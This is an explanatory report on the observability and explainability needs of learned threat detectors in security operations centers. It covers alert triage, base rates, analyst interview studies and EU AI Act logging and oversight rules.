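# Observability and Explainability Requirements for AI-Enabled Threat Detection

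## Learned threat detectors, and what it means to observe and explain them

A learned threat detector is a machine-learning model that scores files, emails, logins or network connections for signs of attack. Its designers collect examples instead of writing down what an attack looks like, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit those examples. Organizations run these detectors alongside older tools that match activity against hand-written rules, and people must decide what to do about the output of both.

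Those people usually work in a security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors an organization's systems, reviews alerts and responds to attacks. Thousands of SOCs exist, and no two have exactly the same structure, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American non-profit research organization MITRE. At a small college, staff with other jobs may do the work, while a large company may run several SOCs under a coordinating one.

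A detector's observability and explainability both matter a good deal to such a team. Observability is how well outsiders can tell from the detector's records what it received, what it did and whether it is working. Explainability is how well someone can explain its decisions in terms that are true of the model and that the reader can use.

### From telemetry to triage

In a hypothetical case, a workstation in an accounts department opens an encrypted connection to an unfamiliar server at 3:14 a.m. and sends a few hundred bytes about once a minute until dawn.

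A detector works on telemetry, the raw records from computers and networks. Here the telemetry starts as packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Analyzing each packet separately takes a lot of computation, so a sensor first groups packets into flows. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) describes the standard grouping as using five properties: source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. The sensor timestamps each packet, updates the record for its flow, and exports that record when the connection closes or stays idle for, say, 30 seconds.

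Software then computes features, the measured properties that the model takes as input, such as bytes sent, packet count, duration and average gap between packets. Most of these can still be measured when traffic is encrypted, which is a large part of why flow-based detection has grown. They also depend on sensor settings that SOC staff may not remember choosing. With a 30-second idle limit, the accounts workstation's one-minute rhythm falls between flow records, so the features miss it unless one of them compares successive flows to the same server. Clock precision also affects the features. In an example from Pekár and colleagues, packets arrive 100 microseconds apart at a sensor that keeps time in milliseconds, so it records the gaps between them as zero.

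The model turns the features into a score. In logistic regression, one of the simplest learned models, the score is

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

where the x's are the features and training sets the constant b and the weights w. The result lies between 0 and 1. A neural network puts many layers of such sums in place of the single one. Suppose the workstation's traffic scores 0.93 and the SOC has set its threshold at 0.90. The system raises an alert. With a threshold of 0.95 it would have raised nothing, and the SOC would have had no notice of the connection at all.

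The alert goes to a SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers logs and alerts in one place. It stays there until triage, the first review, when it is closed or passed on. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labor, in which tier 1 does the triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 hunts for hidden intruders and does forensic work.

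Tier 1 analysts are often very junior. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, by Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, describes five analysts observed at a commercial SOC, all interns with about three months' experience. They escalated alerts that pointed to a successful attack and dismissed the rest, including failed attacks and minor policy breaches. The paper groups the information such an analyst needs under four headings, which for the accounts workstation are whether this kind of alert is relevant to this customer, what other alerts surround it, what the machine normally does, and what evidence there is of an attack and its success. A wrong dismissal at this stage can badly delay the response, because the higher tiers work from the alerts that tier 1 escalates.

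### Learned detectors and hand-written rules

The alerts in that SOC came from rules written for Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic, and from Sigma rules, which describe suspicious log entries. A rule for the 3:14 connection might read "alert when any machine contacts an address on this list." An analyst can open the rule, check the list and see exactly what matched. If the server's address isn't on the list, the rule produces no alert.

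A learned detector might still catch it from the size and timing of the traffic, but the analyst would have no rule to read. The detector computes the 0.93 score from all the features at once, using weights that nobody chose individually.

Rules can be obscure too. The 21 SOC practitioners interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) complained of loosely written signatures and unexplained alarms in the tools they already had. Many SOCs also combine rules with machine learning. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on writing better network detection rules, describes machine learning as a common tool for classifying, ranking and grouping alerts after the rules have fired. An analyst can then understand why a rule raised an alert but not why the model ranked it low.

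Learned detectors score different things depending on their job. Malware detectors work on files, using either their contents or their behavior when they run. Network intrusion detectors work on traffic, as in the example. Phishing detectors score messages and web pages by features such as sender, links and wording, and account-misuse detectors compare logins and user actions with a person's habits. Some of this data is easier to explain to people than the rest. MITRE's guide advises that data from endpoints (laptops, servers and the like) are generally more informative than network data for detecting and confirming intrusions. An analyst can act on an endpoint finding such as "a spreadsheet launched a command shell", while a network finding such as "the variance of packet gaps was low" takes some interpreting.

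Detectors also differ in what they learn from. A classifier learns from examples labeled malicious or benign, and its score roughly measures resemblance to the malicious ones. An anomaly detector learns from a record of ordinary activity and scores departures from it. One common design compresses and reconstructs each event, then uses the reconstruction error as the score. Axelsson wrote in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that anomaly detection is appealing because it promises to catch novel attacks and insiders abusing legitimate access, which are hard to write rules for. Axelsson also noted that an attacker who moves slowly can train the system to treat the attack as normal.

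### Unusual is not the same as malicious

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators hardly used anomaly detection for networks despite the large amount of research published on it. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognizing things that resemble past examples than at finding things that don't. Another part was what they called the semantic gap. A detector's output shows that activity is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack, and the output doesn't show that.

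The accounts workstation shows how wide the gap can be. Its minute-by-minute traffic could be malware calling its controller, a backup program that the IT department installed the evening before, or a license check. All three are unusual for that machine, perhaps to the same degree, so a better measure of unusualness would not distinguish them. Telling them apart requires a fact outside the model's features, such as an installation record. Sommer and Paxson connected the gap to local policy for much the same reason, since sites differ in what they permit.

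A classifier that learns from labeled attacks produces a score that at least refers to attacks, which narrows the gap but does not close it. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of an American supercomputing center, covering 2018 to 2022. About 49% were benign triggers, alerts that correctly match a security event with a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated version of Java that the organization keeps to support an old system. At least another 27% were real attacks that failed. Yang and colleagues argue that both groups act as noise in the labels detectors learn from, because public benchmark datasets mostly sort traffic only into malicious and benign.

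Those alerts came from hand-written rules, so the semantic gap is not unique to machine learning. A learned detector makes the gap harder to bridge, because an analyst who gets only a score has to work out what triggered the alert as well as what it means, whereas a rule already shows what matched.

### Why about one alert in a hundred is real

Because attacks are rare among events, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a detector scores 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. If it raises an alert on 99% of the malicious events and 0.1% of the benign ones, it will produce about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones each day.

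The 10 malicious events produce 9.9 alerts. The 999,990 benign events produce about 1,000. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that any one alert is real:

P(attack | alert) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

or roughly 1%. Overlooking how rare the attacks were to begin with is the base-rate fallacy. Perfect detection would barely help, as it would add a tenth of a true alert per day. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

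Axelsson made this argument with slightly different figures, assuming a million log records a day and two intrusions that each touched ten records. Even with perfect detection, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Cutting that rate to 0.001% would raise the share to 66%, or to 58% if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson expected operators to start ignoring alarms long before the share fell to 2%, although the evidence for this came from power stations, mills and ships because nobody had tested it on security staff.

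Field data look worse than the worked example. At the supercomputing center, a team of nine received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts each day, and Yang and colleagues could connect only 0.01% of them with true attacks. They used a strict definition that counts only successful compromises, and from 2020 the center automated its response to some of the alerts. The data also come from a single SOC with an unusually open network. But the worked example's 1% is a hundred times higher, so the true share could be well above 0.01% and still fall short of it.

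The same arithmetic shows why analysts need reasons as well as scores. Before the alert, the odds that a given event is malicious are about 1 to 100,000. The alert multiplies them by 990 (0.99 divided by 0.001), to about 1 to 101. To reach even odds, the analyst needs further evidence that is about 100 times more likely if the event is an attack than if it is innocent. A high score can move an alert up the queue, but the rest of that evidence has to come from details such as which program opened the connection, who installed it, and what it did next.

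An explanation can direct the analyst's search, though it adds no new evidence about the event because it draws on the same features as the score. For example, "new destination, near-identical intervals" gives the analyst reason to look for a program that connects on a timer. An explanation can also reveal that a score rests on a bad reason. If the score depends mainly on packet gaps of zero, and the sensor's clock is known to be coarse, the analyst has good grounds to distrust the alert.

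When alerts come without reasons, analysts find other ways to cope. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules, skimming by severity and over-reliance on the tool's severity scores. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, where a new $1.6 million malware detector caught the intruders' software and raised a high-risk alarm. The SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action, perhaps because staff there were skeptical of it. Security staff had also earlier switched off the function that would have deleted the file automatically. It is unclear whether a better explanation would have changed the outcome.

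### Records without reasons, and reasons without records

Observability came to machine learning from software operations, where it means understanding a system's internal state from its external outputs, chiefly metrics, events, logs and traces (Badman, *How observability is adjusting to generative AI*). For AI systems, *AI Observability* (Bandam, 2025) also includes the model's inputs, outputs, internal states and performance over time. *What is AI observability?* (Robertson and Kosinski, 2025) adds drift, a change in the data, or in what counts as an attack, that can make a trained model less accurate.

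In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that best practices, validated methods and even common terms for monitoring were still at an early stage. They focus mainly on generative AI, though they consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning.

The natural unit of observability for a threat detector is the decision record, which stores the inputs, model version, score, threshold, explanation and later human action for one decision. Suppose a SOC uses a large neural network and records everything except the explanation. If the network scores a connection 0.93, an engineer can replay it a month later and get exactly the same score, so the detector is observable, but the engineer still can't explain why the score was 0.93.

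Suppose the detector is a decision tree that fits on one page and alerts if the connection's destination is new and its intervals vary by less than two seconds. Anyone can follow it. But if the SOC discards the inputs and overwrites the tree at each retraining, nobody can establish afterwards which branch the connection took, or whether the sensor was even running. At the supercomputing center, investigations after a successful attack took 53 days on average, so investigators may need these records for a long time. Records of alerts alone would not be enough either. The network alerts could not reveal four of the eleven successful attacks that Yang and colleagues matched against them, and an investigator of a missed attack wants the scores that stayed below the threshold.

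Explainability depends on observability, but not the reverse. Someone can explain last month's decision only if they still have the inputs and model that produced it.

### One decision or the whole model

An explanation can cover a single decision (local) or the model as a whole (global). The tier-1 analyst with the accounts workstation wants to know why this connection scored 0.93. The engineer who built the detector wants to know which features it relies on across all traffic, and whether any of them is an accident of the training data. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) call these readers model users and model designers in *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in security, and criticize the literature for often conflating them. A global explanation can easily mislead about a single alert. For example, a detector may rely mostly on byte counts across a year of traffic but have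 given this connection its score because of the hour of the night.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. A self-explaining model produces its explanation in the same computation as its decision. A short decision tree is self-explaining, and so is logistic regression when its features are few and meaningful, because each feature's contribution to the sum is its weight times its value. A black-box classifier, whose inner workings are hidden from the user or too complex to read, needs a post hoc explanation, which is computed after the decision by a separate method. Often this method needs no access to the model's internals, because it works by altering the inputs and measuring how the score changes.

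An explanation may be an attribution, a set of numbers that divides the score among the features. It may also be a counterfactual, which states what change to the input would have changed the decision. For example, had the intervals varied by twenty seconds, the score would have stayed under 0.90. Or it may be a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original.

The line between readable and unreadable models is less sharp than the terms suggest. Nadeem and colleagues class random forests as black boxes, although a random forest is a large collection of decision trees. They also found studies that made a readable model opaque by replacing feature names with integers. Researchers disagree about whether readability reduces accuracy. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), another NIST report, cites sources on both sides, including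 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that in many cases readable models are no less accurate.

A post hoc explainer runs a separate computation from the model's, so the two can disagree. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Phillips and colleagues call this explanation accuracy and are right to distinguish it from decision accuracy. An alert can be correct even when its explanation is unfaithful, and a faithful explanation of a false alert is useful because it lets the analyst see the mistake.

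Stability is the degree to which repeated runs on the same input give the same explanation. Methods that choose their altered inputs at random can be unstable, so two analysts who open the same alert may see different reasons for it. Stability does not guarantee faithfulness, because a method can give the same wrong explanation every time.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough checking. An explanation could reduce this bias by giving the analyst something specific to check. It could also increase the bias if a plausible list of reasons makes the analyst feel that the verdict has already been checked.

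## What security analysts say they need

Most research on what analysts want from an explanation relies on asking them. Nearly all the detail comes from four interview studies with 73 participants in total. Surveys reach more people but ask shallower questions, and companies that sell AI to SOCs ran several recent ones.

### Who answered

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. Senior managers forwarded the survey and helped arrange the interviews. Recruiting this way probably reached more analysts than an open call would have, but it gave managers some say in who took part. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools, so most of the complaints concern alarms from hand-written rules.

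Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 people about learned detectors for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023). They recruited participants through social media, personal contacts and the freelance marketplace Upwork, and paid each of them $40 for about an hour. Only two had the title of security analyst. Seven were managers, and the rest were engineers, developers, researchers and one penetration tester. The researchers excluded the European Economic Area and mainland China because of privacy law. They stopped when new interviews brought up no new themes, and they did not try to generalize, so their counts are not estimates of percentages across the profession.

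*Towards XAI in the SOC* (Eriksson and Grov, 2022), a paper on explainable AI (XAI), draws on interviews with ten people who worked in or supported a single SOC. Most of them had a master's degree.

*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) combined 248 survey responses with 24 interviews on four continents. Nine interviewees worked in tier 1, eleven in tier 2 and four in tier 3, and none had more than seven years' experience. The researchers recruited through professional forums and snowball sampling, in which participants pass the invitation to colleagues, so well-connected people were more likely to take part. Survey respondents saw screenshots of dashboards and picked the kinds of explanation they would act on. The paper doesn't report how many respondents picked each kind, so its findings rest on the interviews.

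### False alarms come first

The people Mink and colleagues interviewed cared more about whether learned detectors were right, and above all about false positives, than about understanding how they work. Security researchers often assume that analysts avoid these tools because they can't understand them. One manager said that customers who find the false-positive rate annoying throw the product out at once. Participants didn't react this way to missed attacks, because they took it for granted that every tool misses some and ran several side by side to compensate. False alarms may also bother them more because someone sees a false alarm the same day, while a missed attack can go unnoticed for months.

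In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. The "99%" in the paper's title comes from a remark by one lead analyst, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers concluded that most of those alarms were benign triggers rather than mistakes by the tools.

One interviewee had a customer who sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers try to insert through web forms, so every sale set off an alarm. The SOC could not switch the rule off because it needed the rule to detect real attacks. The analysts knew exactly which words had matched and why, but that explanation did not stop the false alarms.

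Eriksson and Grov, by contrast, argue that a model with more false alerts may sometimes be preferable if people can understand and analyze its alerts more easily. The two positions are compatible if the main concern is analysts' time. A detector that raises 1,000 false alerts a day, at four minutes each, creates about 67 hours of work. One that raises 1,500, with explanations that let analysts close each in two minutes, creates 50 hours. The interviews can't show whether explanations save that much time.

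### Rules can be hard to read too

Thirteen of the 18 people in the study by Mink and colleagues described machine-learning tools as hard to use in some way. One manager compared the tools' alerts to a car's check-engine light, which shows that something is wrong but not what. An engineer preferred rules because each alert can be traced to the one rule that triggered it.

That advantage shrank when the rules were complex or someone else had written them. The manager who mentioned the check-engine light also described staff searching the company for whoever wrote a signature, to ask what it meant. A researcher who used both kinds of tool checked them in much the same way, by running them against historical data and looking for false positives.

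Rules bought from a vendor can be worse, because there may be no author to ask. Alahmadi and colleagues heard from analysts whose commercial tools described each alarm in one sentence and hid the proprietary logic behind it. One analyst had lost respect for such alarms. Another said that seeing only the matched content and a few bytes after it was not enough to confirm an attack, so analysts had to inspect the raw network data. The SOC cannot see how such a rule works, even if its author could easily explain it. Replacing a learned detector with rules therefore makes decisions readable only if the SOC can see the rules and has someone who understands them.

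### Checking the model and understanding the event

Mink and colleagues described four types of explanation to their participants and adapted the examples to each person's work. For a suspicious file, they ran as follows:

- **Highlighted features:** the model calls the file malicious because it contacts known command-and-control servers, the machines from which attackers direct infected computers.
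- **Prediction confidence:** the model is 90% confident that the file is malicious.
- **Similar examples:** the file resembles three known pieces of malware.
- **Highlighted history:** these are the earlier occasions on which the file was flagged in attacks.

Of the 18 analysts, 15 liked highlighted features, 14 liked confidence scores, 16 liked similar examples, and 16 liked history. But only seven had seen confidence scores in their own tools, and only three or four had seen each of the others, so much of this approval was for features they had not used in practice.

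Mink and colleagues asked what the explanations were for. Ten participants wanted to check whether the model was correct, and nine wanted to understand the security event. Six participants would use confidence scores to judge the model, but none mentioned using them to understand an event. Participants disagreed about how useful the scores were even for judging the model. One manager would write a policy that sends anything below 70% to manual investigation, while a researcher said that a figure like 72% makes security people nervous because they want to be right or wrong.

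Similar examples served both purposes. If the model flags a packet today but passed an identical one two weeks ago, either today's decision is wrong or the SOC missed something then. One engineer would reopen the old case to find out, which is possible only if the SOC has kept the old decision. Participants also wanted limits on what counts as similar. One manager suggested using only examples from the last 90 to 120 days, because attackers' campaigns change, and a developer had found that examples from outside the customer's environment confused people.

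The two needs require different information. For the accounts workstation, "new destination, near-identical intervals" helps someone check the model, but only something like an installation record can show that the traffic comes from a new backup program.

Alahmadi and colleagues collected several cases of this sort. One SOC investigated a surge of network traffic until it learned that another team had deployed a new security tool without telling anyone. Another noticed that a customer's traffic had stopped on a Friday, which was normal where that customer worked. The researchers used such accounts to identify five properties of a good alarm: reliable, explainable, analytical (it supports the analyst's own reasoning), contextual and transferable (it adapts to each organization's network). In the Friday case, analysts needed context far more than a clearer explanation of the detector.

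Participants in the study by Mink and colleagues also had worries. An engineer feared that a wrong explanation would persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack. A manager who had never seen anyone act on an alert without investigating it first questioned, in effect, whether an explanation would save any work. Participants also disagreed about recommended actions. The manager who most wanted to know which addresses and ports to block also called such advice risky. Another said that a tool's suggestions might contradict the playbooks SOCs already have, which are prepared and approved steps for each kind of incident.

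### Ten analysts and two tables of features

Most of these opinions concern explanations in general, but Eriksson and Grov showed their interviewees specific ones, produced with SHAP and LIME. These two widely used post hoc methods estimate how much each feature contributed to a score.

The attack was a simple network scan, in which one machine probes another to see what it is running. As a baseline, the researchers wrote a Suricata rule that raises an alert when a single source sends more than 50 connection requests in one second. They also trained a small neural network on scanning traffic from a public dataset. Participants saw the rule and its alert, then the network's alert without an explanation, then the network's alert with LIME and SHAP explanations. Each method came with a table of the three highest-scoring features, a summary of the training data and text on how the features might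 matter.

The top three features in the SHAP table were the absence of a further header in IPv6 (a version of the internet's addressing protocol), a hop counter of 254, and a TCP window of zero (the window sets how much data the sender will accept). None of these features reflects the many attempts in a short time that define a scan. By contrast, the Suricata alert's title included the name of the scanning technique.

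Participants found some value in the tables. One said the tables showed features nobody would have thought to check and gave a place to start. But overall the group did not think the explanations were enough to make a decision. They saw no advantage in analysis time for either kind of alert, and thought the learned detector's alerts required more knowledge. They also couldn't see how to influence what the model would do next time.

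Many analysts asked for a better understanding of the whole model, beyond what SHAP and LIME gave them for one alert. Eriksson and Grov had expected them to want the machine learning hidden, and changed their plans as a result. The study covered only one SOC and one type of attack. The participants were also used to signatures, so their difficulty with the tables may partly reflect unfamiliarity.

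When Eriksson and Grov asked what makes a good alert, participants said almost nothing specific to machine learning. They wanted to know what triggered the alert, where the sensor was, which machines belonged to the organization and how earlier alerts of the same type had turned out. One participant also suggested showing how accurate the rule or model had been in the past. An alert from a detector that is right one time in three deserves a different response from one that is right one time in 300. A SOC can calculate a detector's accuracy from its own records, without an explanation method.

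### Short answers for tier 1, more detail later

Rastogi and colleagues found that the preferred explanation depended on the analyst's tier. Tier-1 analysts wanted a brief summary, a recommended action and any matching indicators of compromise (known signs of an attack, such as a malicious address). Tier-2 analysts wanted an account that linked alerts from different systems into one sequence. Tier-3 analysts wanted to see the model's internals, its uncertainty and its behavior over time, although only four interviewees came from that tier.

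Analysts rarely wanted to see feature scores first during triage. One would start with the key analysis and immediate actions, and another said that explanations of the algorithm slowed the work down. A SOC manager wanted confidence percentages to come with supporting evidence, such as logs or past incidents.

This seems to contradict the Oslo interviews, where analysts asked to understand the whole model. The most likely reason is timing, since an analyst with an hour to discuss a neural network may well want to know how it works, but may not when facing a queue of alerts.

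Rastogi and colleagues used their findings to propose CORTEX ("contextual role and trust aware explanation"). One component stores each analyst's tier and access rights, and a second gathers threat intelligence and past incidents. A third builds the explanation in layers, and the last adjusts the layers according to which panels analysts open. In their example, a tier-1 analyst sees that a machine has contacted a known malicious address, with advice to quarantine the machine and escalate. If the analyst escalates, tier 2 or 3 can open a timeline of earlier failed logins and, optionally, the feature attributions.

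The CORTEX design suits the stated preferences, but Tier 1 analysts, who dismiss most of the alerts, see the least of the model's reasoning. If a score results from a sensor fault, the attribution that would reveal the fault appears only after escalation. Adjusting the display to what analysts click on could make this worse, because a panel they usually skip may be the one that exposes an occasional mistake.

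The paper also describes a simulated test in which analysts handled ten alerts. Average triage time was 4.1 minutes with basic explanations and 3.3 with CORTEX. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. Rastogi and colleagues do not report how many analysts took part or how many alerts they judged correctly. Trust that matches the model's confidence does not help when the model is confidently wrong.

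### Trust, accuracy and a curve

The abstract of *Too Much to Trust?* says participants were "consistently willing" to accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. The body of the paper supports this with one analyst, who reasoned that extra information that was right 60% of the time would save time in about 60% of cases, and that experience would show which ones. This reasoning leaves out what happens in the other 40% and assumes that analysts find out when they were misled. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never hear about it again. The engineer who told Mink and colleagues about a persuasive but wrong explanation was worried about this case.

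Rastogi and colleagues also present a "trust-explainability curve", in which trust is low when an alert comes with no explanation, rises with a moderate one and falls again when there is too much detail. The curve is conceptual and based on interviews rather than measured behavior. They coded remarks for the level of trust and the complexity of the explanation, gave each remark a trust score and averaged the scores.

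The 20 published remarks, from ten analysts, don't show the fall in trust. Average trust, scored out of ten, rises with complexity, from 4.8 for remarks coded as low to 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. The researchers left out some of the data for space, and the fall may appear there. The coding is also puzzling. In four of the six "high complexity" remarks, analysts praise immediate actions or clear indicators, which the paper elsewhere describes as the simple things that tier 1 analysts want. One of the "low" remarks is a complaint about access rights.

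Too much detail may well put analysts off, and several interviewees said they would skip it. The curve illustrates that complaint but provides no evidence of where the turning point lies or whether decisions get worse beyond it.

### Surveys of trust, and who paid for them

Boughton and Reid surveyed 58 security professionals for *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations* (2025), a University of Portsmouth study. They recruited respondents mainly through LinkedIn and let them decide what "AI" meant. Only 19% had high trust in AI recommendations, and 57% had no formal AI training. One respondent wrote, "If I can't see why it flagged something, I don't act on it." Boughton and Reid add that staff need outputs they can justify in internal evaluations and post-incident reviews.

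Yet 84% of the same group said AI had succeeded in filtering or reducing irrelevant alerts. Filtering is also a decision, and leaving it unexplained is riskier because analysts have no reason to ask about an alert they never see. One respondent credited AI with removing 80% of the junk, but someone would have to sample the removed alerts to check whether they were all junk.

Surveys from 2026 show similar caution on a larger scale, although most cover learned detectors together with language-model assistants, so their results may not hold for detectors alone. The SANS Institute, a security training company, collected 536 responses for its AI survey. According to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. Two-thirds said that AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9%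 said more than twenty times. Analysts most need facts from outside the model when confirming that an alert is real, and a SANS instructor said that practitioners were much less comfortable letting AI do this than letting it classify threats.

SANS also surveys SOCs. Muncaster (2026), in *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*, reported that few had built AI into defined workflows. Elastic, a vendor that distributes the survey results, reports on its page *2026 SANS SOC Survey* that 79% use AI tools and 36% have a defined workflow for them.

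*Chapter 3* presents the security-operations results of a 2026 survey by Darktrace, which sells AI-based detection. In the survey, 92% of respondents said they must understand how a defensive tool makes decisions before they can trust it, and 74% were limiting AI's autonomy until explainability improves. But 89% also said they already had good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs. Perhaps they can see enough to review a recommendation but not enough to let the tool act alone, or perhaps it is easy to agree to "good visibility" in a questionnaire. A Darktrace article republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, adds that 86% don't allow even small remediation actions without human oversight.

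Two companies that sell automated alert investigation, and so have a commercial interest in showing that SOCs can't keep up, have published workload figures. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a Dropzone AI survey in which 55% of alerts were never investigated or validated. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* puts the share of uninvestigated alerts at 28% and the average thorough investigation at about 75 minutes. It surveyed 250 security professionals, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026). Even the lower share helps explain why analysts ask for short answers at triage.

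### What preferences cannot show

Asking analysts what they need cannot show whether explanations improve their decisions, no matter how many are asked. An analyst can prefer an explanation that leads to more mistakes, especially if it is quick to read and fits what the analyst already suspected. To find out, researchers have to run an experiment in which analysts judge alerts with known correct answers, with and without explanations, and count both the attacks they dismiss and the harmless events they escalate.

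Analysts' preferences also can't show whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of a failed login for the user "admin". Instead of highlighting words from the log, CORTEX would report that there were repeated attempts across several machines, that "admin" is not a valid user there, and that the activity matches a known attack campaign. An analyst would rightly prefer this, because it is real evidence about the event. But software could retrieve the same facts whatever the model based its score on. If the score came from the hour of the day, the explanation would look just as convincing, and the analyst would have no reason to doubt the model.

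A SOC that gives analysts the information they ask for needs to label what drove the score separately from what a search found afterwards.

### Needs by role and moment

The table groups analysts' stated needs by when they arise. The needs in the first two rows have the broadest support. Fewer people raised those in the last two, and only one participant asked for an account of how the model changes between retrainings.

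| Moment | Main readers | What they say they need | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Tier-1 analysts | A short reason for the alert, matching indicators, facts about the machine and the organization, a next step | Rastogi and colleagues; Alahmadi and colleagues; Eriksson and Grov |
| Investigation | Tier-2 analysts | A timeline of related alerts, the underlying data, similar past cases and how colleagues handled them, threat intelligence | Rastogi and colleagues; Mink and colleagues; Alahmadi and colleagues |
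| Post-incident review | Tier-3 analysts, managers | An explanation they can reproduce and defend, with the model version, configuration, training data and time | Rastogi and colleagues; Boughton and Reid |
| Model maintenance | Detection engineers, developers, tier-3 analysts | The features the model relies on, its past accuracy, what changed at retraining, a way to report errors | Mink and colleagues; Eriksson and Grov; Rastogi and colleagues |

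## What laws, guidance and log schemas ask a detector to record

Few of the needs in that table are legal requirements. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making some of them compulsory, but its strict rules don't apply yet and probably won't cover most threat detectors when they do. Data-protection law already applies, mainly to what happens after the detector produces a score. The other sources are non-binding guidance and two public log formats, which a SOC can adopt but will have to extend.

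### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its heaviest duties on the providers and deployers of systems it classes as high-risk. Providers develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers use it in their work. A SOC that buys a detector is a deployer and its vendor is the provider, while a SOC that trains its own detector is probably both.

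The European Commission's online edition of the Act contains the official wording on logging (*Article 12*), information (*Article 13*) and oversight (*Article 14*).

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The article doesn't specify log fields for most systems. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as cameras that pick out faces in a crowd, where logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A threat detector that logged only the equivalent items would keep the inputs that led to its alerts but no information about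 the attacks it missed.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must give the accuracy it measured, the known circumstances that could change that accuracy and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. They must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". On a plain reading, a provider could comply without attaching a reason to every alert, as long as deployers can still make sense of the scores. The accuracy figure comes from the provider's tests and may not hold on the deployer's network.

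Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, but it doesn't require evidence that the bias has fallen. The stop requirement is awkward for threat detection because stopping a detector that only raises alerts leaves the network unwatched. If a detector disconnects machines by itself, overseers also need a way to reconnect them.

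Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and monitor the system in use. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would cover the 53-day average investigation at the American supercomputing center. But the duty applies only to logs under the deployer's control, and a SOC that rents its detector as a cloud service may control very few of them.

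None of these duties binds anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the starting date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation's recitals attribute the delay to a lack of readiness among technical standards and national authorities. The missing standards include the one most relevant to a detector's designers, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervision agency, lists it as still in development in December 2025.

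Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. It is unclear how this applies to detectors that retrain every week. Updating the weights alone may not count as a significant design change, but adding new features or switching to a new type of model might.

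### When a threat detector is high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU product law covers and that needs a third-party assessment. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, such as being a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A detector that guards a power company's network might seem to fall under Annex III.

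Under Recital 55, however, a component intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as a safety component, according to the wording the Council of the EU published in 2024. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no exemptions by themselves. The 2026 amendment added a list of excluded uses to Article 6, which includes user assistance, performance optimization and quality control but not cybersecurity. The cybersecurity exclusion therefore still depends on the recital and the definition of a safety component.

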